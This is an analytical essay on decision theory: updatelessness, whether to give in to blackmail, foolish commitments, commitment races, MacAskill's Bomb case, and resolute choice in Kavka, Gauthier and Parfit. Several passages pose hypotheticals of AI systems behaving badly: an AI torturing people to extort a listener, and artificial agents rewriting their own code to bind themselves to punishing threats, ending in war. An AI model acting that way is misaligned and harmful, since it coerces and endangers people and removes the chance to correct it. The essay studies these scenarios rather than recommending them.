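Suppose the politician can recognise a committed threatener because he has given a lawyer irrevocable instructions to publish unless she pays. (The threat alone would not be enough evidence, for the reason given under Reading A.) She could pay anyone who has done this and refuse everyone else. If the mix of types stays as it is, this is her best policy so far, because she pays only the two committed threateners in every 100 people and loses 0.02 per meeting. But the 28 responsive threateners now get nothing, and each could get paid by giving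 a lawyer the same instructions. Once they have all done so, she again pays 30 people in every 100 and loses 0.3 per meeting.

The forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a general trade-off of this kind. An agent that lets its later actions depend on information can respond correctly in some situations, but others may be able to exploit it. Here, the information is whether the threatener has hired a lawyer. Using it reduces the politician's losses to almost nothing if the mix of threateners is fixed, but doesn't help her if the threateners adapt.

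The same difficulty came up in a dispute under Samin's post. Samin had recommended treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threat, even if the stone's behaviour does not seem to depend on how people respond. A reader objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her, or an animal too stupid to predict what she will do. But if she does, other agents can gain by making themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that she should swerve for natural boulders, because swerving doesn't cause more of them to roll at her. In Samin's view, she should not swerve for an agent that turned itself into a boulder because it expected somebody to swerve, even if it never predicted what she in particular would do.

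A comment in another forum thread, *I ignore all threats of blackmail*, applies the same rule to an AI that is torturing people and offers to stop in exchange for something. The listener should refuse if the AI started the torture to blackmail them, but accept if it started because it enjoys torture, since the deal then makes both sides better off. The comment also considers an AI that started the torture as blackmail because it misjudged the listener. Under a strict version of the rule, the listener still refuses, and the torture continues.

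This rule answers the objection in principle, because under it the politician holds fixed only those committed threateners who would exist whatever people did. For example, she could pay a man who threatens people out of spite without encouraging anyone else to become spiteful. In practice she has to guess his motives, and if she pays spiteful people, other threateners have a reason to pretend to be spiteful. Threateners can also employ people who really have no choice. One of Samin's readers gave the example of customer service staff whose job is to give complainants nothing and never pass their complaints up. Another reader correctly answered that the relevant agent is whoever sent the subordinate and benefits from the result, but this only helps a target who can find out who that is.

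If committed threateners do respond to how people treat them, refusing can be the better policy even when Reading C recommends paying. Suppose there are five of them, and four would give up after the politician refused throughout her first 100 meetings. She would lose 50 units in those meetings and 10 in every 100 after that, whereas if she paid she would lose 30 in every 100. Under either policy she would have lost 60 units after 200 meetings, and from then on she would lose less by refusing. But she needs some reason to think that the four would give up, and her own refusals may not be enough to persuade them.

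### One refuser among many payers

Threateners who deal with a large group have little reason to care about any one member. *Blackmail, continued*, another forum post, gives the example of American prosecutors who bring an exaggerated list of charges so that defendants will plead guilty to a lesser one. For this to work, prosecutors must occasionally try someone who refuses and obtain a very long sentence. Announcing that she will never accept such a deal does not protect a defendant, because prosecutors can use her as the example that frightens everyone else. The post concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

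One commenter imagined ten updateless agents among 1,000 causal ones and thought the ten would still be vulnerable to threats. Suppose a threatener cannot tell the 1,010 agents apart, gains 1 from each agent who pays, and loses 10 each time he carries out a threat. If the causal agents pay and the updateless ones refuse, threatening everybody gains him 1,000 and loses him 100, a net gain of 900. If one payer becomes a refuser, his net gain is still 889. Threatening everybody would lose him money only if at least 92 of the 1,010 refused.

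The ten refusers could try to identify themselves so that the threatener could threaten only the others. Another commenter pointed out that this might not be enough, because the 1,000 payers would also have to believe that he could tell the difference. Otherwise they might see the refusers escape and start refusing too. He may therefore prefer to punish the ten even when he knows that they will never pay. Someone else doubted that prosecutors consider such signals at all, and suggested that they routinely threaten many charges and punish anyone who does not plead guilty. Someone replied that prosecutors follow this routine because it works, so they would presumably drop it if enough defendants refused.

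The thread offers some rough evidence on that last point. One commenter had seen estimates that 90% or more of cases end in plea bargains, and thought the courts could not handle ten or twenty times as much work if defendants stopped accepting them. If this is right, a mass refusal would end the practice, but a single defendant who refused would only get a longer sentence. Forum comments are weak evidence about the American justice system, but these make it plausible that the number of threateners can depend heavily on what people do in general and hardly at all on what any one person does. A person in that position can correctly treat the number of committed threateners as fixed, as on Reading C, and if there are too many of them she should give in.

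This changes if other people decide the same way she does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a group of ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. Causal agents stay home unless they already expect the other nine to vote. A functional agent votes, because she knows that the others reason as she does and will reach the same conclusion. By the same argument, a functional agent deciding whether to refuse a threat should count the effect of everyone who would refuse for the same reasons.

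Suppose that 100 of the payers among the 1,010 targets, including the politician, decide by the same reasoning. If that reasoning leads them to refuse, there will be 110 refusers and 900 payers. The threatener would gain 900 and lose 1,100 by threatening everybody, so he stops. If only 20 payers, including her, share the reasoning, there will be 30 refusers and 980 payers. Threatening everybody is still worth 680 to him, so he continues, and all 20 suffer for refusing.

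She will rarely know how large her group is. Let *q* be her credence that it is large enough to stop him. If she pays, so does the rest of the group, and she loses 1. If she refuses, she loses nothing when the group is large enough and 10 when it is not, so her expected loss is 10 × (1 − *q*). Refusing is better only if *q* is above 0.9. That condition is hard to meet, since people who say they oppose giving in to blackmail may reason quite differently when they receive a letter.

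Threateners can reason alike too. A commenter under Samin's post argued that, on the face of it, targets and threateners face the same choice. A target would like to refuse whatever threateners do, so that they learn to leave her alone. A threatener would like to make threats whatever targets do, so that they learn to pay. The commenter thought that cooperation between targets might tip the balance towards a world without threats, but that other differences between the two sides might tip it the other way. Samin is more confident that sensible targets would prevail. He says that if a way of making decisions encourages others to become boulders, an agent can simply avoid making decisions in that way. (His post is mainly about a compromise in which the target refuses only some of the time.)

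Samin's advice works best on threateners who have not yet decided whether to commit themselves to carrying out their threats. A threatener who committed himself years ago, expecting people to give in, will carry out his threats even if every target has since resolved to refuse. Refusing may still discourage others from making the same commitment, but the politician has to count him among the threateners she cannot deter.

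## Setting current beliefs aside: how foolish commitments arise

A politician who refuses every threat relies on her estimate of how many threateners she cannot deter. Suppose she decided to refuse years ago, when she knew little about blackmail. She correctly believed that 30 in every 100 people would threaten a payer, but she thought nearly all of them were responsive and only 0.1 in 100 people were committed threateners. The true figure is 10 in 100. As before, a refuser loses 10 units to each committed threatener, and a payer loses 1 unit to each of the 30.

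| Figures used | Committed, per 100 | Responsive, per 100 | Loss per meeting from refusing | Loss per meeting from paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What she believed | 0.1 | 29.9 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| The truth | 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

On her old figures, she would have lost thirty times as much by paying as by refusing. In fact, she loses 100 units in 100 meetings by refusing, more than three times the 30 a payer would lose.

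She soon gets evidence of the mistake when ten people in her first 100 meetings threaten her, although everybody knows that she refuses. If she chose a policy from her current beliefs, she would now start paying. But an updateless agent chooses from her earlier beliefs, which gave ten threats in 100 meetings a probability of less than one in a million billion. Under those beliefs, her losses are an extraordinary run of bad luck and refusing is still the best policy. The foolish-commitment problem is that she therefore keeps refusing despite the evidence.

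### Three ways an earlier self can be wrong

As Dai's urn example showed, an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill questioned this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using a choice of sandwiches. Suppose he once thought he preferred avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. He argues that if he has to do what is best according to his prior, he should take the avocado, which is plainly wrong. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, replied in the comments that the agent should compare policies. Even on the old prior, "take whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "take avocado", and after the tasting it means taking the hummus.

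The politician's earlier self could have allowed for evidence in the same way. Suppose she had been 99% confident that there were no committed threateners and had given 1% credence to there being 10 in 100. Her average estimate would still have been 0.1 in 100. But she could now do better than refusing every time, by refusing the first threat she receives and paying after that. If nobody is committed, nobody makes the first threat and she loses nothing. If 10 in 100 are committed, one of them threatens her after about ten meetings and costs her 10 units, and she then pays threateners at 0.3 units per meeting. She loses about 37 units over 100 meetings, against 100 for always refusing. (A gang could exploit this by sacrificing one member so that the others get paid, so she might want to refuse several threats before she switches.)

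An earlier self who was sure that the figure was one in 1,000 would reject this policy, because she would expect to meet a committed threatener eventually and to pay all 30 from then on. So the damage comes as much from her confidence as from her average estimate. The most familiar source of foolish commitments is a badly calibrated prior, which gives the wrong probabilities to possibilities the agent has thought of.

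She may also never have conceived of the possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty with the example of someone who plays a board game without knowing that a crucial rule exists. If it had never occurred to the politician that anyone would threaten a known refuser, she would have expected to lose nothing whether she always refused or refused only the first threat. She would have had no reason to prefer the policy that saves her 63 units. Even a one-in-a-million credence in the ten committed threateners would have given her one. Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan after discovering a possibility it had never conceived of.

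They also point out that an agent's priors may be arbitrary, or may come from principles that it would reject on reflection. One well-known principle is to give equal credence to every possibility when no evidence favours any of them. If the politician uses this principle and divides threateners into committed and responsive, she expects half of them to be committed, so she commits to paying. But suppose she lists ten sorts of responsive threatener, according to how they predict people, and counts the committed ones as an eleventh sort. She then expects only 2.7 of the 30 to be committed. By that estimate she would lose 0.27 per meeting by refusing, so she commits to refusing. Her policy depends on how finely she classifies people. Correcting one estimate would not fix this, because she would make the same kind of mistake about the next question.

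### Commitment races

She could reduce all of these risks by learning more before she commits. *The Commitment Races problem* explains why some agents would have reason not to wait. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about, even if someone arranged them maliciously. He calls such agents consequentialists, though the word has a broader meaning in ethics.

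An agent like this is a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, since it gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for it. For the same reason it is a bully, and will threaten someone whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. In everyday life, concern for reputation usually hides this. A child may refuse to hand over his lunch money because paying once would invite more bullying. But reputation matters less when the stakes are very high or the agent expects few later dealings.

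Suppose that two such agents play Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while each loses 10 if they crash. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other must choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so he swerves. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel before learning that the other has done so, because a driver who waits may find that she has to swerve. But once she has thrown out her wheel, she can't swerve even if she learns that the other driver has thrown out his too. The same reasoning applies to blackmailers and their victims, and to two people dividing a sum of money.

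"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other. Kokotajlo treats clock time as only a helpful metaphor. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, and at each point it yields to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose Ann throws out her steering wheel on Monday and Bea, having heard nothing about Ann, throws out hers on Wednesday. They crash, and Ann gains nothing from acting two days earlier. But if Bea had correctly predicted on Sunday what Ann would do and resolved to swerve, Ann's commitment would have influenced Bea before Ann made it.

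This gives each agent a reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to end the game just before the other does. The agents would all benefit if everybody learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. Kokotajlo accepts that they also have reasons to keep thinking, but he argues that the race makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. A commitment that looks stupid to an observer with more time may therefore still tempt them.

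In Chicken, whether a driver should commit depends on her credence *r* that the other has already committed. If she commits now, her expected payoff is (1 − *r*) × 1 − 10*r*, or 1 − 11*r*. If she waits, she will swerve if she finds that the other has committed, and we assume that otherwise both swerve and neither gains or loses. Waiting is then worth −*r*, so committing is better only when *r* is below 0.1. But if both drivers' credences are below 0.1, both commit, and both are wrong about the other. A race to commit can therefore produce badly calibrated priors as well as harm the agents who have them.

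Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once, so it is a way of entering the commitment race. Macé and colleagues add that an agent known to be updateless has an advantage over one that keeps updating, which could push early artificial agents to adopt such policies before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities. Kokotajlo thinks machines may be more prone to this than people because they could make binding commitments by altering their own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't bind herself to do it. He presents all this as a serious possibility but says he is not certain that it is a big problem.

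In his example of a disaster, two artificial agents each think briefly about commitment races, then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are mathematical rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. Many years later the agents meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

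Kokotajlo gives no figures, but an example shows how two reasonable rules can conflict. Two agents, A and B, must divide 100 units of land, and neither gets anything unless they agree. A can use all 100 units, but B can use at most 50. The Nash rule maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both agents the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3.

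Suppose A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and B to the Nash rule. A claims 66.7 units and B claims 50. Together they claim 116.7 units, but only 100 are available, and each regards the other as a bully who must be punished. If they had happened to adopt each other's rules, A would have claimed only 50 and B only 33.3, leaving 16.7 units unclaimed.

### The Bomb case

The agents in these examples do badly because their earlier beliefs were wrong or incomplete. MacAskill's main objection to functional decision theory concerns an agent whose earlier beliefs were right. She faces two open boxes and must take one. The Left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The Right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right, and she left a note saying that she did expect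 this. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, is happy with her life, and will never meet another predictor.

A functional agent takes Left. If her decision procedure outputs Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb, and she would save $100. If she values her life at $10 trillion, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of a hundred-billionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Causal and evidential agents both take Right because they can see the bomb.

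MacAskill argues that taking Left breaks Guaranteed Payoffs, a basic rule of rationality that he thinks any plausible decision theory must respect. Under this rule, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each option would bring should choose the option with the highest utility. He adds that a version for agents who are nearly certain would work equally well.

Several people defended Left in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Demski compared the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then complains that the bet looks irrational now. Another commenter said MacAskill's objection was like calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Others brought up Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if he predicts she will pay him $1,000 once they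 reach town. When they arrive, she knows that keeping the money would leave her better off, so Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to keep it. But if she would keep it, the driver leaves her in the desert.

The obvious objection is that the agent in Bomb knows the error has happened. MacAskill does not find it compelling to judge her by how well she does in other possible worlds. The comparisons with gambling and flying also leave out that she can still save her life for $100, whereas passengers can't get off a plane after it has crashed.

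The hitchhiker is a better example for the defenders, because she could also still change her mind. But she is paying for a rescue she has already received. The agent in Bomb gets nothing for taking Left, and the benefit of the policy goes entirely to versions of her who never see a bomb. She is closer to the agent who has lost the toss in counterfactual mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* also discusses Bomb and compares following such a policy to cooperating with one's past self.

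Demski also objects that MacAskill's description of the problem starts too late. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and should judge the agents by how they do across all the results of that procedure. An agent who would take Left almost never faces a bomb. MacAskill's description starts after the rare error, so it leaves out the far more common cases in which her policy saves her $100.

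It also matters what the predictor foresaw. One commenter noticed that MacAskill says the predictor simulated the agent, but does not say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when Left looks empty and Right when there is a bomb in Left. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the predictor leaves Left empty. In the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs, the real agent sees the bomb, takes Right, pays $100 and lives. An updateless agent would follow this policy too, so the dispute arises only if the predictor foresaw what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

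If the simulated agent did see a bomb, an agent who sees one cannot be sure that she isn't the simulation. She might reason that her choice will not hurt her if she is the simulation, but Left will kill her if she is real, so she should take Right. The commenter thought this reasoning was sound for someone who cares only about herself, and that updateless theory cannot represent such a person, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which individual in them is "me". Someone else replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but said that the agent had made no such commitment.

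Another commenter suspected that the tiny probability and the horrible death were distorting people's judgement, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. With an error rate of 1%, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, compared with $100 for taking Right. An agent who sees the fine in the Left box would pay $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right. Refusing to take Left seems reasonable, but far fewer people would call taking it bizarre. The problem has the same structure, so some of the force of MacAskill's example seems to come from the bomb.

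An agent who sees the bomb also has a practical reason to take Right. As someone pointed out in the same thread, she is more likely to have been wrong about the predictor than to have witnessed an error this rare. Let *q* be her earlier credence that the predictor was a fraud who always planted a bomb, and suppose she values her life at $10 million. A policy of taking Left then costs about *q* × $10 million, so it is better than paying $100 only if *q* is below one in 100,000. Hardly anyone could reasonably be that confident about a dead stranger's ability to predict. An updateless agent whose prior includes realistic doubts therefore takes Right as well.

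### Bad luck or a foolish commitment

The politician and the agent in Bomb each follow a policy that turns out badly for them. Only the agent in Bomb is right to call this bad luck, though the politician can call it that too. To tell the cases apart, imagine that each agent forgets only which branch it is in and keeps everything it now knows about the general facts, such as how many threateners are committed or how often a predictor makes mistakes. If it would still choose its policy, it has had bad luck; otherwise, its commitment was foolish.

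| Case | General facts | Best policy, not knowing the branch | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A refuser meets a committed threatener | 2 committed, 28 responsive | Refuse: loses 0.2 per meeting, against 0.3 | Bad luck |
| A refuser who relied on the figure of 0.1 | 10 committed, 20 responsive | Pay: loses 0.3 per meeting, against 1.0 | Foolish commitment |
| A payer loses the toss in counterfactual mugging | Fair coin, honest Omega | Pay: worth $4,950 | Bad luck |
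| Bomb as MacAskill describes it | One error in a trillion trillion | Take Left | Bad luck |
| Bomb with a fraud who always plants the bomb | The prediction does not depend on the agent | Take Right | Foolish commitment, if she had committed to Left |

The dispute over the land depends on facts about other agents. Suppose A would lose 100 units in a war, and can either claim 66.7 units from everyone it meets or settle for 50. Agents who share its rule would accept either claim, and agents who follow the Nash rule would go to war over the larger one. If a fraction *f* of the agents A meets follow the Nash rule, claiming 66.7 has an expected value of 66.7 × (1 − *f*) − 100*f*, which falls below 50 once *f* exceeds 0.1. A was therefore unlucky if it met the only Nash follower in a thousand agents, but its commitment was foolish if a third of all agents follow that rule, even though it only wanted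 to protect itself.

Calling a policy foolish doesn't necessarily criticize the agent who committed to it. If the politician had good evidence for her figure of 0.1, she committed reasonably, even though the policy was bad. One of MacAskill's commenters observed that decision theory needs some notion of what an agent knew at the time, so that we can call someone rational who takes a good gamble and loses. The luck-or-folly test is instead based on what the agent knows now, because it is meant to assess a commitment that the agent still has to keep or break.

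The distinction between general facts and facts about one's branch isn't always easy to apply, because the politician learned both the figure of 10 in 100 and which branch she is in from the same threats, as with the blackmail letter. It may help to imagine her advising a colleague who is about to meet another 100 people from the same population. She would tell him to pay. The distinction is harder to draw when a single event affects many encounters, as when one coin toss decides the outcome of a hundred muggings.

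A threatener can also try to influence the verdict. Suppose only two people in 100 are actually committed, and the politician has resolved to drop any policy that fails the test. The 28 responsive threateners would gain by convincing her that more than three are committed, perhaps by sending her letters from blackmailers who do not exist. If they succeed, she starts paying and all 30 collect. She could protect herself by resolving never to reconsider, but then she would keep refusing and lose 1.0 per meeting if ten people in 100 really were committed.

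## When philosophers say an earlier plan still binds

Long before anyone proposed an updateless theory, philosophers were asking whether a person should stick to an old resolution. In their cases, someone adopts a sensible plan, but when the time comes to carry it out, doing so will no longer benefit her. Because she actually made the plan, at a known time and with known beliefs, nobody has to guess what an imaginary earlier self would have thought. Philosophers still disagree about whether those earlier beliefs should guide her now.

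### Three plans that are costly to carry out

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the first case in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). A nation, N, can reliably protect itself from nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. N is confident the threat will work if N means it, but if N is bluffing, its rival will probably find out through leaks or spies. Yet if the rival attacked anyway, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent civilians and the fallout might destroy the human race.

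Some invented figures make Kavka's case easier to compare with the others. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm, counting everybody, and retaliation would add 20. The chance of an attack is 50% if N doesn't sincerely intend to retaliate and 1% if it does. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 units if N forms the intention and 50 if it doesn't. Once an attack has come, though, retaliating raises the total harm from 100 to 120.

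David Lewis's essay *Devil's Bargains* (1984) describes the resulting paradox that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it. One could escape the paradox by concluding either that forming the intention is wrong or that retaliating is right. Lewis accepted that an agent could rationally intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be irrational.

Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) removes the moral issue. The philosopher David Gauthier retells it in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). A wealthy scholar offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he believes that she sincerely intends to drink a toxin at eight tomorrow morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, so she has little hope of fooling him. By morning she will already either have the million or not, so drinking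 will only make her ill. Kavka thought that it could not be rational to drink, but if she agrees with him and expects to be rational in the morning, she can't sincerely intend tonight to drink.

The hitchhiker from the dispute over Bomb, who must pay for her rescue once she is safe in town, comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Parfit's version, the stranded traveller cannot lie convincingly, so the driver knows whether the traveller will pay the promised reward. In the table below, the rescue again costs $1,000, the traveller values rescue at $1 million, and the woman in the toxin puzzle would pay $10,000 to avoid a day's illness.

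| Plan | Carry it out | Never adopt it | Adopt it sincerely, then abandon it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drink the toxin | +$990,000 | $0 | +$1,000,000 |
| Pay the driver in town | +$999,000 | $0 | +$1,000,000 |
| Retaliate, if an attack comes anyway | −120 units | −100 units | −100 units |

In the toxin and hitchhiker cases, the last column has the best result, but nobody can choose it in advance, because someone who intends to abandon a plan hasn't sincerely adopted it. The scholar and the driver would both notice. The hitchhiker might still get that result by changing her mind in town.

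### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended carrying out such plans in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His view, called resolute choice, is easiest to understand as a response to three principles that all sound reasonable.

- Whole plans: if an agent would choose a plan when a single choice at the start settled everything, she should also choose it when she will have to carry it out step by step.
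- Follow-through: when she reaches a later step, she should do what her chosen plan prescribes for it.
- Separability: at each step, she should choose as she would if her decisions began there, ignoring how she arrived.

The hitchhiker cannot satisfy all three principles. If she could settle everything with one choice in the desert, she would choose to be rescued and pay, so this should be her plan under the whole-plans principle. Follow-through then requires her to pay when she reaches town. But under separability she should keep her money, because someone who simply found herself in town would have no reason to give a driver $1,000.

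McClennen distinguishes three kinds of agent by how they respond to such conflicts. A myopic agent adopts the plan without noticing that she will abandon it, so she violates follow-through. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would not pay, treats the plan as unavailable and resigns herself to staying in the desert, so she violates the whole-plans principle. A resolute agent gives up separability and pays. McClennen defends resoluteness on the practical ground that the resolute agent does better by her own standards, since the driver rescues her and leaves the other two behind.

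In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. She also sets out the obvious objection that a commitment seems redundant if the agent already prefers what she committed to, and irrational if she prefers something else. Once the hitchhiker is in town, her resolution to pay is only a fact about her past. She already has the benefits that made it worth adopting, so it is hard to see how it could give her a reason to pay.

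In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit supports the objection with an example adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who can see that threats are now useless, prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug, but it doesn't follow that burning the manuscripts is rational. In Parfit's view, a person can likewise have good reason to become trustworthy and still act irrationally when she keeps a costly promise.

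A defender of resolute choice can reply that burning the manuscripts did nothing to drive the robber away, while paying is what the driver wanted. Parfit would answer that the hitchhiker needed only the intention to pay, since the driver had already rescued her by the time she paid. This answer works well if the driver reads intentions, but it is weaker if he predicts actions, because then a person who will change her mind in town does not get the ride, however sincere she is in the desert. Even then, she cannot affect his prediction once she is in town, so someone who accepts separability will still tell her to keep the money.

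### Gauthier's change of mind

Gauthier also thought that agents should sometimes carry out costly plans, but he changed his mind about which ones. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it was rational for an agent to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational for her to retaliate when deterrence fails. On this view, she carries out the threat if she still judges that making it was rational given what she knew then, even though she now knows that it failed. She may drop the plan if her circumstances are quite different from those she envisaged, or if she decides that she never had good reason to adopt it.

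This test judges by what the agent believed when she adopted the plan. N compared an expected loss of 1.2 units with one of 50 and formed the intention to retaliate. It knew that an attack was possible and has found no mistake in its reasoning, so it retaliates. Parfit quotes Gauthier's explanation that the expected value of the deterrer's policy depended on her willingness to stick to it, and replies, "But why should she remain faithful now?"

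Gauthier gave up this test in *Assure and Threaten* but still rejected the ordinary view that an agent should always take whichever action will be best from now on. He argued that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting the effects of both the actions it recommends and the actions it makes possible, such as sincere promises.

Gauthier uses the toxin puzzle to defend this. Suppose the woman could have herself tied to a couch before midnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that released the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof of her intention, the million dollars would be worth a night of discomfort and a day of illness. Deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it gets her the same money without the uncomfortable night, so Gauthier concludes that drinking is rational. His opponents can accept that she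 should use the couch and still deny that, without it, she has any reason to drink in the morning.

Gauthier didn't want to require people to keep every promise. Someone might sincerely promise to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks she should obviously break the promise, since doing so would only slightly inconvenience her friend. But he also didn't want to excuse people from every promise they could have improved on. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something worth $100 to him, when the seller would have accepted $50. If the buyer thought it rational to back out whenever he discovered he had offered too much, sellers who knew this would refuse to deal with him.

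He therefore holds that keeping a burdensome promise is rational only if the agent now expects her life to go "better than had one given no assurance at all". The buyer meets this condition because what he received is worth at least what he is paying, but the woman with the interview does not.

Gauthier then generalizes this to any act that an agent could not sincerely have performed while intending to do otherwise later. The agent compares two expectations:

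1. How well her life will go if she does the best thing compatible with her commitment.
2. How well it would have gone if she had made no such commitment.

The agent compares how well she expects to do if she keeps the plan with how well she would expect to have done had she never made it. If keeping it is at least as good, she keeps it. Otherwise, she does whatever is best for her now. She calculates both values from her current beliefs, which include everything she has learned since making the plan. But because she compares keeping the plan with never having made it, rather than with abandoning it now, she may reject an action that would benefit her more from now on.

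The new test treats promises and threats differently. A promise that gets someone to help has already worked when the agent has to keep it, whereas the agent has to carry out a threat only if it has failed. Gauthier describes two farmers who maintain a shared lane. When his neighbour proposes to stop helping, one farmer threatens to let the lane decay. If the neighbour stops anyway, letting the lane decay would leave the farmer worse off than maintaining it alone, which he would have done if he had never made the threat. Carrying out the threat therefore fails the test. Since the farmer can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier admits that this undermines his earlier defence of deterrence.

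### Putting refusals and muggings to the test

The test gives the following results if each plan stands alone. Gauthier himself discusses the toxin, promises and failed threats. The results for the blackmailer and Omega are new applications of his test. The Omega result requires that the agent heard about the game before the coin toss and resolved to pay.

| Plan | Keeping it | Never having adopted it | Verdict |
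| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay the driver after the rescue | +$999,000 | $0 | Keep |
| Drink the toxin after receiving the money | +$990,000 | $0 | Keep |
| Retaliate after a failed threat | −120 units | −100 units | Drop |
| Refuse a blackmailer who threatens anyway | −10 units | −1 unit | Drop |
| Pay Omega after losing the toss | −$100 | $0 | Drop |

The blackmail figures come from the politician example. If the politician had never resolved to refuse, this blackmailer would still have threatened her, and she would have lost 1 unit by paying. She loses 10 by sticking to her resolution, so she drops it and pays. This is true whether or not the blackmailer is responsive, since a responsive one who wrongly expected her to pay would also have threatened her if she were known to pay.

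Her resolution to refuse fails for the same reason as the farmer's threat. It succeeds only if nobody threatens her, so if she ever has to act on it, it has already failed. A responsive threatener can predict that she will compare the two expectations and pay, so he threatens her. All 28 responsive threateners return, and she loses 30 units over 100 meetings, just as she did when she updated on everything. Gauthier's later test therefore brings back the capitulation problem when it is applied to single plans.

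Omega would also foresee that the agent will drop her resolution after tails, so it would give her nothing after heads. By following the test, she turns a game worth $4,950 on average into one worth nothing. (In Nesov's original story, she has no resolution to test, so she simply keeps her $100.)

Gauthier noticed the same kind of loss in an example without a supernatural predictor. A farmer wants his neighbour's help and can promise to help in return. The exchange has an 80% chance of leaving the farmer with 8 units and a 20% chance of leaving him with nothing, while working separately would give him 5. Promising and keeping the promise whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, so he would like to make it. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 instead of 5, and he fails the test.

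The farmer could promise to help only if he is lucky. But the neighbour gets 10 units if the farmer returns the help and none if he does not, so this promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 units to the neighbour, who can get 9 by working separately. The neighbour therefore refuses, and the farmer ends up with 5 units and the neighbour with 9. An unconditional promise would have given them an expected 6.4 and 10. Gauthier's earlier test would have let them make that deal, because it uses the farmer's beliefs before the outcome was known. The agent who has lost Omega's toss is in the same position as the unlucky farmer.

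### Testing a whole policy

Gauthier responds by testing a general policy instead of each promise or threat separately. A company may lose money by retaliating against a competitor's price cut but still be better off than if it had never had a policy of retaliating. If so, it retaliates. Similarly, an agent may carry out a failed threat if her policy of making threats has benefited her enough overall.

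The politician does much better on this version. If two in every 100 people are committed threateners, she loses 20 units with her policy of refusing, compared with the 30 she would lose without it, so she keeps refusing even when a committed threatener approaches her. If ten in every 100 are, she loses 100 with the policy and 30 without it, so she drops it. This is the same calculation as Reading C, and it gives the right answer both when she is unlucky and when her commitment was foolish.

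But the policy can justify only limited losses. Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. The disaster would outweigh everything she had gained from her policy, so she would not carry out the threat and cannot sincerely make it. N's threat of nuclear retaliation is a natural example.

Refusals have a similar limit. Suppose the politician, after her 100 meetings, expects only one more. She could lose 15 units by refusing the last blackmailer, but would lose only 1 by paying him. Refusing would bring her total losses to 35, compared with 31 if she had always paid, so she gives in. A responsive threatener can work this out too. She becomes worth threatening again if he makes his threat serious enough to wipe out what she has saved by refusing other people.

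In an example from Parfit, two people share a desert island, and one regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. Neither can hide his intentions, so the victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational. He later held that people need not keep a disposition they know has made their lives worse, which would let the victim hand over the coconut.

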